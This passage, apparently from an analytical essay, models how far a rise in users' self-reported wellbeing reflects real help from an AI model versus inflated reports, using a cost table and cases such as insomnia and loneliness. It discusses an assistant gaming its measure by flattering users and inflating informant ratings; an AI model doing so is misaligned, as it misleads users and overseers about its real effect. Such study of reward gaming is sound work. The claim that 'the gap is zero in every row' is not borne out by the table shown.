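| Relative cost of help (c) | Rise from real help | Real share of the rise in self-reports, no penalty | Real share, unlimited penalty |
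|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 33% | 71% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 17% | 50% |
| 20 | 0.05 | 5% | 20% |

Inflating both measures equally takes five times as much effort as inflating self-reports alone, so under an unlimited penalty, most of the rise is real only if c is below 5. With three outside measures that the assistant has to influence separately, the limit rises to 13. But the gap is zero in every row of the last column, so the company can't use it to tell which row describes its assistant. If help and inflation also compete for the same limited conversation time, as tasks do in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the optimiser may do only whichever takes less effort.

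The argument is most convincing for problems such as insomnia, where effective advice exists and flattery can't easily change a recording of someone's sleep. It is much weaker for loneliness, where real help is hard to provide. A lonely user may also have only one or two possible informants, who know little about her life beyond what she tells them, so their ratings are easy to inflate.
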